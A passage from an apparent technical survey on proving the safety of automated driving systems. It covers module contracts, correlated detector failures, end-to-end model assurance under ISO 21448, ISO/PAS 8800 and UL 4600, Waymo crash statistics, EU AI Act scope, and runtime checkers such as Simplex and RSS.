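Communication between teams is another source of gaps. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) write in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that members of the AUTOtech.agil project often did not know what information their colleagues needed about the signals through which modules report their own performance. They propose a procedure with named roles, in which safety engineers work down from hazards, the experts for each function work up from its known weaknesses, and both groups revise the interface documents together.

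Tests of the complete system can find some problems that nobody anticipated. Waymo considers it impossible to encounter every rare event on the road, so it simulates such events in closed loop, for instance a car suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes. A separate AI system, the Critic, searches the simulated and real drives for bad driving. Simulation makes it practical to repeat whole-system tests for each update, which weakens the case for module tests as the only alternative to road testing. The results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

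### Two detectors in the same fog

Engineers often multiply the failure rates of separate modules, which is correct only if the modules fail independently. Suppose a car has a camera detector and a lidar detector, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog. Each detector misses one pedestrian in 20 in fog and one in 2,000 in other weather. Each still misses about one in 1,000 overall, so its separate test results look the same as before. But in fog both fail together in 1 of 400 encounters, even if their failures are otherwise unrelated. Across all weather, the joint failure rate is about 1 in 40,000, 25 times as high as multiplying their overall miss rates suggested. Testing each detector alone would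 not reveal this unless engineers sorted the results by weather.

Schubert and colleagues cite research showing that perception quality depends on measurable conditions such as time of day, weather and vehicle speed. The same conditions can affect several modules at once. For example, low sun that blinds the pedestrian detector could also blind the camera that reads traffic lights.

Engineers can write the shared cause into the contracts. Each detector would then guarantee one rate in clear weather and another in fog, and the planner would slow down or stop the car when fog appears. In the example, this removes almost all of the joint failures, provided the car recognises the fog. Modules can help by reporting how well they are working, as with the quality vectors in AUTOtech.agil. But while the car is driving, a detector cannot directly measure how many pedestrians it misses, because that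 would require information about the people it did not detect. Schubert and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as comparing the outputs of several networks and treating strong disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. However, networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, which this comparison would not reveal.

This reply covers only the causes that engineers know about. Two detectors could share a weakness that nobody has identified, such as a type of clothing that was rare in both sets of training data. To find such a weakness, engineers have to test both detectors on the same pedestrians and count how often both miss. By the same formula as before, showing a joint miss rate of one in a million would take about three million encounters, which would eliminate most of the reduction in testing gained by testing modules separately.

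### When prediction and planning rely on each other

Contracts work best when each module relies only on those before it, but prediction and planning often depend on each other. The car plans around what a pedestrian is likely to do, and the pedestrian's behavior depends in turn on what the car does. Ullrich and colleagues warn about this circular reasoning, which limits how far engineers can safeguard modules one by one.

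Suppose that, of 100 pedestrians waiting at a kerb, 99 will stay there if the car keeps going, and all will cross if it slows down. The prediction module forecasts this correctly. The planner evaluates keeping the car's speed, receives the forecast that the pedestrian will wait, finds the road clear and drives on. The plan and the forecast justify each other. Slowing down would have been just as consistent, because the pedestrian would have crossed and the car would have been right to stop. The contracts permit either outcome. When the car drives on, one pedestrian in 100 still steps out, perhaps because they have not noticed it.

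In terms of contracts, the prediction module guarantees a good forecast if the car follows its plan, and the planner guarantees a safe plan if the forecast is good. The argument is circular because each guarantee implies the other's assumption and nothing else supports either one.

Ullrich and colleagues describe a similar dependence in perception. Some newer systems analyse the situation first and use the result to decide where to look closely, which saves computing time. If the analysis finds nothing important on the left pavement, the perception module checks it less often and may miss a child there. The object list then contains no child, which supports the original finding.

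Engineers can break such a circle by making the planner's safety independent of the forecast. For instance, the planner could assume that any pedestrian might walk into the road at 2 m/s at any moment. The car from the braking example needs about 20 metres to stop. At full speed it covers that distance in about 1.5 seconds, during which a pedestrian could walk about three metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within three metres or so of its path, which on many streets means everyone on the nearer pavement. The guarantee would be sound, but few passengers would accept a car that slowed down so often.

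Another option is to order the dependence in time, so that each forecast uses only the plan from the previous cycle and each new plan uses only the current forecast. If the car starts in a safe state, and every cycle that begins safely also ends safely, the car stays safe. This is difficult to show for every cycle because small errors can build up. For example, the planner that Zhu and colleagues retrained started each new plan 0.70 m/s too fast. Each plan would have passed a check with a tolerance of 1 m/s, although the car could gain speed with every new one.

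The remaining option is to treat prediction and planning as one module, with a contract that assumes a correct object list and guarantees that the car avoids the people on it. Engineers would test the two together in closed loop and would no longer need to specify what passes between them. They could still approve the detector and the brakes separately. But if the situation analysis also steers perception, perception is part of the same circular dependency and has to join the module. The contract then covers nearly all of the driving, and only parts such as the controller and the brakes can still be approved separately.

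## How can an end-to-end driving model be shown to be safe?

Engineers can't divide the safety argument by module if one network does nearly all of the driving. Developers often fine-tune a network already trained for general image tasks, but testing that network beforehand helps little. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, which makes any earlier validation obsolete. They also doubt that a formal proof is a sensible goal, because developers use these networks for relationships too complex to write down.

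### Dividing the argument without modules

Engineers still need to divide the safety case for an end-to-end model into parts small enough to check. They can divide it by traffic scenario, training data, development step or the measured behaviour of the whole car, and most proposals combine several of these.

According to Ullrich and colleagues, the German research project VVM reduces the endless variety of traffic to a manageable set of scenarios within the ODD, and engineers then specify and test the car's behaviour in each. These tests check what the car does, so they also work for a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret, but an end-to-end network needs more of them per scenario. Suppose engineers vary a crossing pedestrian's walking speed (five values) and distance (six), the light (four), the road surface (three) and the car's speed (five). Testing every combination takes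 1,800 runs. With separate modules, the detector needs tests only for walking speed, distance and light (120 runs), the planner for everything except light (450), and the brakes for surface and car speed (15). That makes 585 runs, provided that light affects only the detector. Simulation makes the extra runs practical. The larger difficulty is that an end-to-end policy needs realistic camera images in all 1,800 runs, while the planner's 450 runs need only object lists.

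An argument divided by data starts from the assumptions in the learned model. A programmer who assumes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks has to write this down, whereas a network can absorb the same assumption from recordings in which nobody crosses elsewhere. Ullrich and colleagues therefore want engineers to check such assumptions through the data as well, for instance by measuring whether the images a car encounters on the road differ from its training images. If they do, the developer can restrict the ODD or retrain the network. It remains unclear how much a given difference reduces safety, and the paper leaves the details of the method to future research.

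Waymo also divides its safety assessment into stages before and after release. According to Ullrich and colleagues, the company sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Before a release, Waymo can only predict from simulation and test drives whether the car will meet these criteria. Afterwards, it compares the predictions with what happens on the road, and revises both the car and the prediction method where the two don't match.

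### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for shortcomings in a system's intended function and for the conditions that trigger them. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) apply the standard to a hypothetical car that passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop, which happens because nobody specified that hidden areas can contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The remedies are to include hidden areas in the car's model of the world and to require that the car can respond to people it can't yet see. If the car uses learned models to perceive and decide, their training data must also contain labeled hidden areas.

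The first remedy is hard to verify in a plain end-to-end policy. In a modular system, an engineer can add a "may contain a person" zone to the messages and check that it appears. With a single network, the developer can add recordings of people driving slowly past parked vans to the training data, then test whether the car slows down too. But the network may have learned to slow down for narrow streets, and would then still pass a row of vans on a wide street too fast. An extra output that marks hidden areas would show that the network recognises them, but not that it uses this information in planning.

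ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. According to Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, it calls for identifying hazards specific to the AI's behaviour, defining clear boundaries and interfaces for AI components, checking the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring during operation. Nolte and colleagues add that engineers are expected to complete the safety analysis of the whole system first, but that the standard gives no method for connecting that analysis to the AI. For a detector, the connection can be a number, such as a maximum miss rate, which a data team can test on labelled images. For an end-to-end policy, the AI team gets the same requirement as for the whole car, roughly "do not hit pedestrians".

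UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product. It lists topics the case must address, including machine learning, and requires independent assessment and indicators that track safety in service. It sets no maximum crash rate and leaves the architecture to the developer. A car driven by a single network can therefore conform, but the developer has to persuade an assessor that tests of the whole car are enough.

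| Standard | Main demand | Difficulty with a single network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them | Hard to confirm that a remedy changed the cause |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive AI and data requirements from the system's safety analysis | The AI's requirement is nearly the car's requirement |
| UL 4600 | Complete, independently assessed safety case | Less evidence from inside the system |

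### HySAFE-AI: listing the ways a network can fail

Two established methods help engineers find dangerous faults. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers rate each possible failure of a part from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

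*HySAFE-AI*, a 2025 NVIDIA study by Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, gives three reasons why these methods are poorly suited to large driving networks. A brake valve works or fails, but a network's output can be wrong to varying degrees. Engineers can't trace cause and effect through millions of interacting parameters. A network's behaviour also depends on what it has just seen. A conventional fault tree would show the entire network as one box, so engineers couldn't use it to find what to improve.

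Their solution is to analyse the model's individual parts as far as its design allows. They assembled a reference model from two published systems, GAIA-2 and GenAD. It compresses camera images into latent numbers, predicts how the scene will develop and plans a path. For each part, they translated the standard failure descriptions into typical AI faults. For example, "incorrect value" became a hallucination, such as a phantom pedestrian on the highway. They then proposed a countermeasure for each fault, mostly monitors that check the network's output, and rated the faults again.

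| Part | Example of a failure | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene prediction, compressed to save computing | Phantom pedestrian | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 9 × 7 × 1 = 63 |
| Processing of motion over time | Wrong forecast for another road user | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 9 × 7 × 1 = 63 |
| Training data | Fails to recognise new vehicles such as e-scooters | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 9 × 6 × 1 = 54 |
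| Path planning | Physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 |

The analysis gives developers a structured list of hazards, ranked to show which to fix first. Compressing a network to fit a car's computer ties for first, although it might look like a purely technical step.

The improvement in the right-hand column is an assumption. All the ratings come from expert judgement, and Pitale and colleagues set the detection rating with countermeasures to 1, the best possible value, in all eight rows of their full table. They report no test of whether the monitors catch these faults. If detection improved only to 2, the top rating would fall by half instead of three quarters. The frequency ratings don't change, so the network would produce phantom pedestrians as often as before.

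The method also assigns each failure to one part of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can trace causes through the network. A wrong forecast could come from the processing of motion over time, from the image compression or from both. To identify the source, engineers would have to alter one part at a time and measure the effect. Pitale and colleagues describe their analysis as partial and warn that the added monitors take computing time, which could slow the car's reactions.

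### An Assurance 2.0 safety case for Wayve

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, divide the safety argument by development work, without relying on the inside of the network. They build on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Like other safety cases, it links each claim to evidence, but it also requires developers to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. They must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the claim that a car yields to pedestrians, a defeater could be that every pedestrian in the tests was an adult.

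The framework divides the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, in three steps:

1. By phase: defining requirements, testing, and operation after release.
2. By stage within each phase, following international standards. This gives five, six and four stages, 15 in total.
3. By factor within each stage: people, tools, methods, materials (such as datasets and test results) and the organisation. For each factor, a second claim states that someone has checked the evidence.

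A full case has at least 150 parts, because each of the 15 stages has five factors and five checks. None of these parts corresponds to a software module, so the structure fits an end-to-end policy as well as a modular system. If the training data changed, engineers would also know which parts of the case to review, such as those on datasets and test design.

Chen and colleagues applied it to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end system, and presented three extracts. The extract on requirements cites a report that scores the quality of the training and test data. The extract on testing covers staff, and its evidence that a test manager is suitable is the manager's résumé, backed by a report that checks their qualifications and experience. The extract on operation lists methods such as fleet monitoring and incident analysis, along with audits of those methods.

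The extracts list the documents a complete case would contain but not their contents, so they include no data-quality score, test result or crash rate. They also contain no defeaters, the main addition in Assurance 2.0. A structure that covers every stage of development can still miss hazards. For example, the pedestrian between parked cars appears in the case only if somebody thinks to write that test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are qualitative and not sufficient for complex evidence.

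Evidence about the development process is still useful because it affects how confident assessors should be after a car passes its final tests. Suppose a safe car always passes and an unsafe one passes one time in ten. Assessors who were already 90 per cent confident because the car was carefully developed will be about 99 per cent confident after a pass. Those who started at 50 per cent will reach only about 91 per cent. Koopman, whom Nolte and colleagues cite, argues that machine learning weakens this initial confidence because it departs from the usual engineering discipline. The Warwick framework could restore some of it, but includes no method for calculating how much.

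### What Waymo's crash record can show

The most direct evidence comes from cars already on the road. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is such a small number, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between roughly 85 and 99 per cent. Crashes with any reported injury are more common and show where the difference lies:

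| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's figures come from crash reports that the US road safety agency NHTSA requires, while the human figures come from police records, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes. It also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but can't adjust for time of day. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo produces these statistics itself, but publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

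Other methods give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA and compares the proportions of different crash types, so it needs no mileage figures. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with Waymo's, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

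The average human driver is also an easier standard than the competent driver in the UN's new rules, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo has no mileage data for sober, attentive drivers, so it can't calculate their crash rate. But even if impaired or distracted drivers caused half of the serious crashes in the human figure, Waymo's reduction would still be about 90 per cent. Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths.

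Waymo combines the results of all the software versions that drove these miles. It argues that researchers also group different versions and manufacturers when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles would leave too few for reliable comparisons. About 100 million of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions account for a large share of the total. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 per cent at 170 million miles to 94 per cent at 220 million and 95 per cent at 271 million.

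A bad version could still go unnoticed in the total. Suppose the software that drove the last 10 million miles had serious crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have about two such crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 95 to 91 per cent. The record is therefore better evidence for Waymo's approval process than for any one version. If dozens of versions have passed the same checks and the fleet has stayed safe, the next version will probably be safe too, as long as it resembles the earlier ones. A switch to a new architecture would weaken that inference.

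Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they reveal a problem sooner. In a week of 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 crashes with a reported injury, while Waymo's cars have averaged fewer than three over the same distance. A new version that had as many of these crashes as human drivers would stand out within a week or two. Because this evidence comes only after release, approval still has to rest on the safety case.

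Waymo's record also provides little evidence about a pure end-to-end policy, because the statistics can't separate the contribution of its large models from that of its validation layer.

### Do any rules require modules?

The UN rules of June 2026 apply to the whole car, so a single network can meet them in principle. Parts of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, are easier to meet in detail with separate modules. The regulation requires the manufacturer to explain the system's layout, the function of each unit and the signals between units, and it names failure mode analysis and fault trees as possible bases for the safety argument. But it also accepts similar methods, so a manufacturer could legitimately try an adapted analysis such as HySAFE-AI.

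The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles likewise concerns the car's behaviour and the manufacturer's safety management. The United States has no federal approval step for driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. China began a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in November 2023, in which authorities assess the manufacturer's safety processes and the vehicle's performance in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. None of these regulatory systems requires driving software to be built from separate modules. Ullrich and colleagues see a different problem for developers, because the rules vary so much between countries that one product must satisfy several sets.

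The same survey calls automated driving a high-risk system, but the EU's AI Act does not apply its requirements for high-risk AI directly to cars. The Act divides the EU's product laws into two lists and puts the laws on approving motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I. For high-risk AI in Section B products, Article 2(2) applies only Article 6(1) (which classifies systems as high-risk), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this wording, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It leaves out the articles on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight.

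The AI Act's high-risk requirements can still affect cars indirectly, because Articles 102 to 109 amend individual product laws. Article 103, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* quotes, concerns farm vehicles. It requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when adopting further approval rules for AI safety components in those vehicles. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for the laws on motor vehicles. Future EU vehicle rules may therefore demand more evidence about training data, but the current approval rules still determine what a developer must show.

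The 2026 amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exclude, for example, AI that only adds convenience, but a driving network still qualifies because its failure endangers people. Nolte and colleagues observe that the Act's definition of AI is broad enough to include any sufficiently complex system of rules, so a hand-written planner could fall under it too.

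### Problems that come from the road

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, argue that developers blame AI for difficulties that any driverless car would have. No developer can foresee every situation on public roads or predict what other people will do, and there is still no agreed way to measure whether a car drives safely. In their parked-cars example, the fault lay in a specification that left out hidden pedestrians, and a hand-written planner built from it would have driven just as fast. The Tempe crash supports their argument, because people had written the prediction rules that failed there.

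They attribute fewer problems to AI itself. Engineers can't inspect how a network reaches its output, a small change in the input can change the output a great deal, and the developer has to show that the training data covers the conditions in which the car will drive. They recommend starting with analyses that don't depend on the technology, by defining the ODD, the scenarios and the required behaviour, and then turning to the risks specific to AI. They also call for monitoring after release and grounding the fleet in severe cases.

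The paper argues a position without testing a vehicle, but its distinction is useful. An end-to-end developer can list hidden pedestrians as a hazard as easily as a modular one, but their only evidence that the remedy works is how the retrained network drives.

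## Do separate safety checkers combine the strengths of both designs?

A developer who can't prove what a learned planner will do can still limit what the car does with its output. The planner proposes a path many times a second, and a separate, simpler component, called a runtime monitor or checker, tests each path before it reaches the steering and brakes. The car follows the path if it passes, and otherwise gets a new path from the planner or falls back on a prepared manoeuvre, usually braking.

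Suppose the end-to-end policy from the opening scene ignores the pedestrian and plans to continue at 10 m/s. A checker with its own lidar detector finds that the planned path runs through occupied space and triggers the brakes. Engineers don't have to know in advance why the network might miss someone. Emergency braking played this role in Motional's test with the cyclist.

### Why the proof can move to the checker

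The idea comes from control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, a capable controller that nobody can verify runs beside a simple verified one, which takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, apply it to driving in three steps:

1. The checker tests the planner's proposed action. If it is safe, the car carries it out.
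2. If not, the checker sends the violated limits back to the planner, which proposes a new action.
3. If the new action also fails, the car carries out the checker's own safe action.

The car carries out only actions that passed the checker's test or that the checker itself supplied. If the test never passes an action that is unsafe in the current situation, and the checker's own action is always safe, then every action the car carries out is safe. This argument makes no assumption about the planner, so the developer can retrain the planner without repeating the proof.

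The hard part is meeting the conditions the checker depends on. Its test must be correct, and it must operate only in the circumstances for which engineers verified it. The car must also always have a safe action that leads to a situation where another safe action is available. A checker that first reacts when the pedestrian is two metres ahead fails this last condition, because braking would be too late.

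Bansal and colleagues avoid learned perception in the checker by using a geometric lidar method. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers a child one metre tall up to 45 metres away, but a half-metre box only up to 20. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds can stop within 45 metres from about 21 m/s, and within 20 metres from about 14 m/s. The smallest obstacle that the developer wants to cover therefore sets the speed limit.

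Even without a formal proof, a checker can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If these failures are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. By the formula used for road testing, showing this directly would take about 30 million hours of driving. Testing the two parts separately would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous proposal, and about 3,000 dangerous paths that the checker must all reject. Engineers can generate those paths in simulation.

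### A following distance with a proof

A checker needs rules that a computer can evaluate. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a highway can't stop others from hitting it.

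The simplest rule sets the minimum distance to a car ahead in the same lane. It assumes a bad case, in which the lead car brakes hard while the following car is still speeding up. The following car then brakes, but only gently:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
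|---|---|---|
| d_min | Minimum gap between the front of the following car and the rear of the lead car | – |
| v_r | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the lead car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the following car | 0.5 s |
| a_accel | Strongest acceleration of the following car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Weakest braking that the following car will apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
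| b_max | Strongest braking expected of the lead car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the following car covers 10 + 0.4 metres during its response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. Braking from there takes 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres. The lead car needs 20² / 16 = 25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which the car covers in 2.2 seconds.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the following car must brake by at least b_min once its response time is over, and a stopped car must not set off. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become too small. At that moment, the remaining distance is just enough for the prescribed response, which ends with either a safe gap or a standstill without contact. The same reasoning applies whenever the gap becomes too small again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally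 verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. It treats the two cases separately, assuming that a car must stop and change gear to switch between them.

The rules also suit a checker because it can compare the car with each of the other vehicles in turn and apply the strictest limit on acceleration, without considering every combination of movements.

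The guarantee can fail if the assumed values are wrong. If the lead car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is almost three metres shorter, and in the worst case the following car hits it at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). Engineers could assume the lead car might stop instantly, but the required gap would then grow to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set the values.

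### Checking every path of a race car

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes a checker called the Supervisor, which was built around such rules and tested on the planner of a driverless race car. Eicher works for TÜV SÜD, which supported the research. The approach splits the safety requirement as ISO 26262 allows, so the planner doesn't have to meet any safety level if the Supervisor meets ASIL D. Every path to the controller has to go through the Supervisor so that nothing bypasses the check.

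To decide what to check, the researchers listed everything the car interacts with, such as the road, other vehicles and traffic rules, and asked how a faulty path could cause danger in each case. A safe path must avoid collisions, start at the car's real position, stay within the limits of the tyres and of the vehicle, and obey the rules. The objects on which the check relies must also be correct. For the tyres, the condition at every point on the path is

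√(a² + (v²κ)²) ≤ μ·g

where a is the acceleration or braking along the path, v the speed, κ the curvature, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car at 20 m/s needs 8 m/s² just to follow the curve. If the path also calls for braking at 4 m/s², the total is 8.9. The path passes on a dry road with μ = 1, but fails on a wet one with μ = 0.6, where the limit is 5.9.

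The planner supplies two paths each time, one for normal driving and an emergency path that ends at a standstill. If either fails the check, the car follows the last emergency path that passed. The car therefore always has an approved way to stop, which meets the condition in the Simplex proof as long as the situation ahead develops as the rules assume.

The Supervisor classified all 32 simulated critical scenarios correctly, including one in which another car overtook and cut in, and raised no false alarm on recordings from the real race car. Both tests were easier to pass than these results suggest. For moving vehicles, the simulation test accepted either classification between the earliest and latest sensible moments to react, and Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these periods generously. In the recordings, the race car had kept wide margins to other cars, so a false alarm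 was unlikely.

### How Waymo, NVIDIA and GM check paths

Waymo's validation layer has the same position in the car as the Supervisor but, according to Waymo, is itself AI-based. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo describes it as a "hard backstop". A learned checker could recognise that a school bus makes an apparently clear road dangerous, which a distance formula cannot. But engineers can't verify such a checker in a few lines, so Waymo has to show through tests that it works. The layer reduces the risk from the planner, but at least its learned parts lack the kind of proof that Simplex offers.

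NVIDIA uses a second complete driving system instead of a pure checker. It describes a safety-certified perception and planning stack that runs beside an end-to-end stack with the Alpamayo model. Its executives have given different explanations of how the car chooses between the two. Cragun describes an arbitration layer that evaluates both paths in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes Huang, the chief executive, as saying that in situations of low confidence "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system". The car may well use both methods, but the difference matters because a switch that depends on the network's own confidence would miss errors the network makes confidently, while an evaluation of the path itself might catch them.

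GM places guardrails after its path generator, but Agarwal argues that guardrails alone aren't enough. He says that adding them to a pure end-to-end model makes the car safer, but the model is still hard to inspect and validate and needs just as much data. He gives this as the reason GM's compound AI includes readable tracks and maps. The guardrails can also use these tracks and maps, which help to penalise collisions and reward progress during training. If the guardrails rejected a path, engineers would then be able to examine the tracks and maps as well as the rejection.

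| Design | Source of the path | Check | If the path fails | Evidence or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and colleagues | Any planner | Fixed formulas | Last approved emergency path | 32 simulated scenarios, race-car recordings |
| Bansal and colleagues | Any planner, tested with an end-to-end model | Geometric lidar detector | New path or braking | Simulation |
| Waymo | Jointly trained model | AI-based layer with physical limits and traffic laws | Layer blocks it | In driverless service |
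| NVIDIA | Reasoning stack and classical stack | Arbitration layer | Path from the other stack | Production software for Mercedes-Benz |
| GM | Learned path generator | Physics, drivable space, safety margins | Not specified | Published strategy |

At the September 2026 conference where Cragun spoke, a PwC consultant said that combining rule-based safety limits with end-to-end AI was the mainstream approach in development, though he gave no figures. A car that combines them still has to be tested as a whole. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues put the required safety level at around one failure in 10 to 100 million hours and argue that no single tool can demonstrate it. They propose combining road tests, simulation and monitoring of cars in service.

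### When the checker makes the same mistake

The estimate that a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours assumed that the planner and the checker fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of the planner's dangerous paths results from an object missing from a list that the checker also uses. The checker passes all of these, so a dangerous path gets through about once in 100,000 hours, 100 times as often as estimated.

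Bansal and colleagues prove more generally that a checker loses its guarantee if it uses data from a processing stage that also feeds the module it is checking. Let f₁ be the probability that an error in the detector makes the car act unsafely, and f₃ the probability that an error in the shared earlier stage also misleads the checker. If both the detector and the shared stage fail, a fully separate checker leaves no risk, but one that uses the shared stage leaves a risk of f₁ × f₃. For illustration, if f₁ were 0.5 and f₃ were 0.4, that risk would be 20 per cent.

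In several of the designs, the same error could mislead both the planner and its checker. The Supervisor uses the objects detected by the planner's perception module and assumes they are correct. In the race car, data sent by radio was meant to ensure this, but city pedestrians don't transmit their positions. GM's guardrails share an encoder with the path generator if they take the drivable space from the model's own outputs. In Waymo's large model, the World Decoder produces both the car's paths and the signals for validating them, so the validation layer is separate but may not be fully independent. NVIDIA's classical stack is better protected because it has its own perception, although a dirty camera could mislead both stacks if they share it.

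Bansal and colleagues make one exception, allowing a checker to use a learned module that has no influence on the module being checked. Their checker takes lane markings from the driving network so that it can ignore obstacles outside the car's path. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, as a car with broken brakes would be. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't fully fit it, because lane markings and obstacles come from the same end-to-end model, TransFuser++, and an error in a shared layer could corrupt both.

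The usual way to reduce shared failures is to use different sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, and estimate that this would cut the data needed to validate perception from a billion hours to around 100,000 hours. Waymo similarly argues for combining cameras and lidar with radar, which still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. But different sensors help only where their weaknesses differ, as the example of two detectors in fog showed.

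### Braking for no reason

A checker could block every unsafe path by rejecting all paths, but then the car could not drive, so developers also have to limit false alarms. Suppose a checker tests ten paths per second and wrongly rejects one in a million. It performs 36,000 tests an hour, so a single car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would do so 36 times an hour, and each unnecessary stop could surprise the driver behind. Uber added a one-second pause before emergency braking to try to avoid such stops.

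Bansal and colleagues propose a checker that uses lane markings to divide the road into zones. It brakes for an obstacle that the network missed in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Its predecessor treated its whole field of view as critical and could only respond with a full stop. Bansal and colleagues report that the new checker reduces unnecessary caution. They tested it in a simulator on roads without traffic, in daylight and clear weather, with parked obstacles that they made the network miss.

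Sending the violated limits back to the planner can also prevent needless stops. If the checker reports the position of a missed obstacle, the planner may find a path around it. With this replanning, the car completed 29 of 39 routes in nuPlan. But the test had to use a conventional planner, because TransFuser++ has no input for such limits. A checker can therefore reject an end-to-end policy's path more easily than it can help the policy find a better one, so a planner with readable inputs still has an advantage in this respect.

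Braking is also not always safe. *AutoAgent0*, a driving system from October 2026, normally lets the car follow only paths that pass a full check. If none passes, the car brakes cautiously, but *AutoAgent0* (2026) states that this last resort does not carry the same assurance as a checked path. Stopping on a railway crossing, for example, could be the worst choice.

### Scenes that the rules leave out

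A fixed rule covers only the situations it was written for. If the lead car hits a bridge pillar, it stops far faster than it could by braking, and the 43-metre gap may be too short. A checker that compares paths only with visible objects would approve driving past the waiting school bus at full speed, because no child is on the road yet. RSS includes a rule about areas with limited visibility, so a checker can slow the car near parked vehicles, but it still would not take into account that lessons have just ended.

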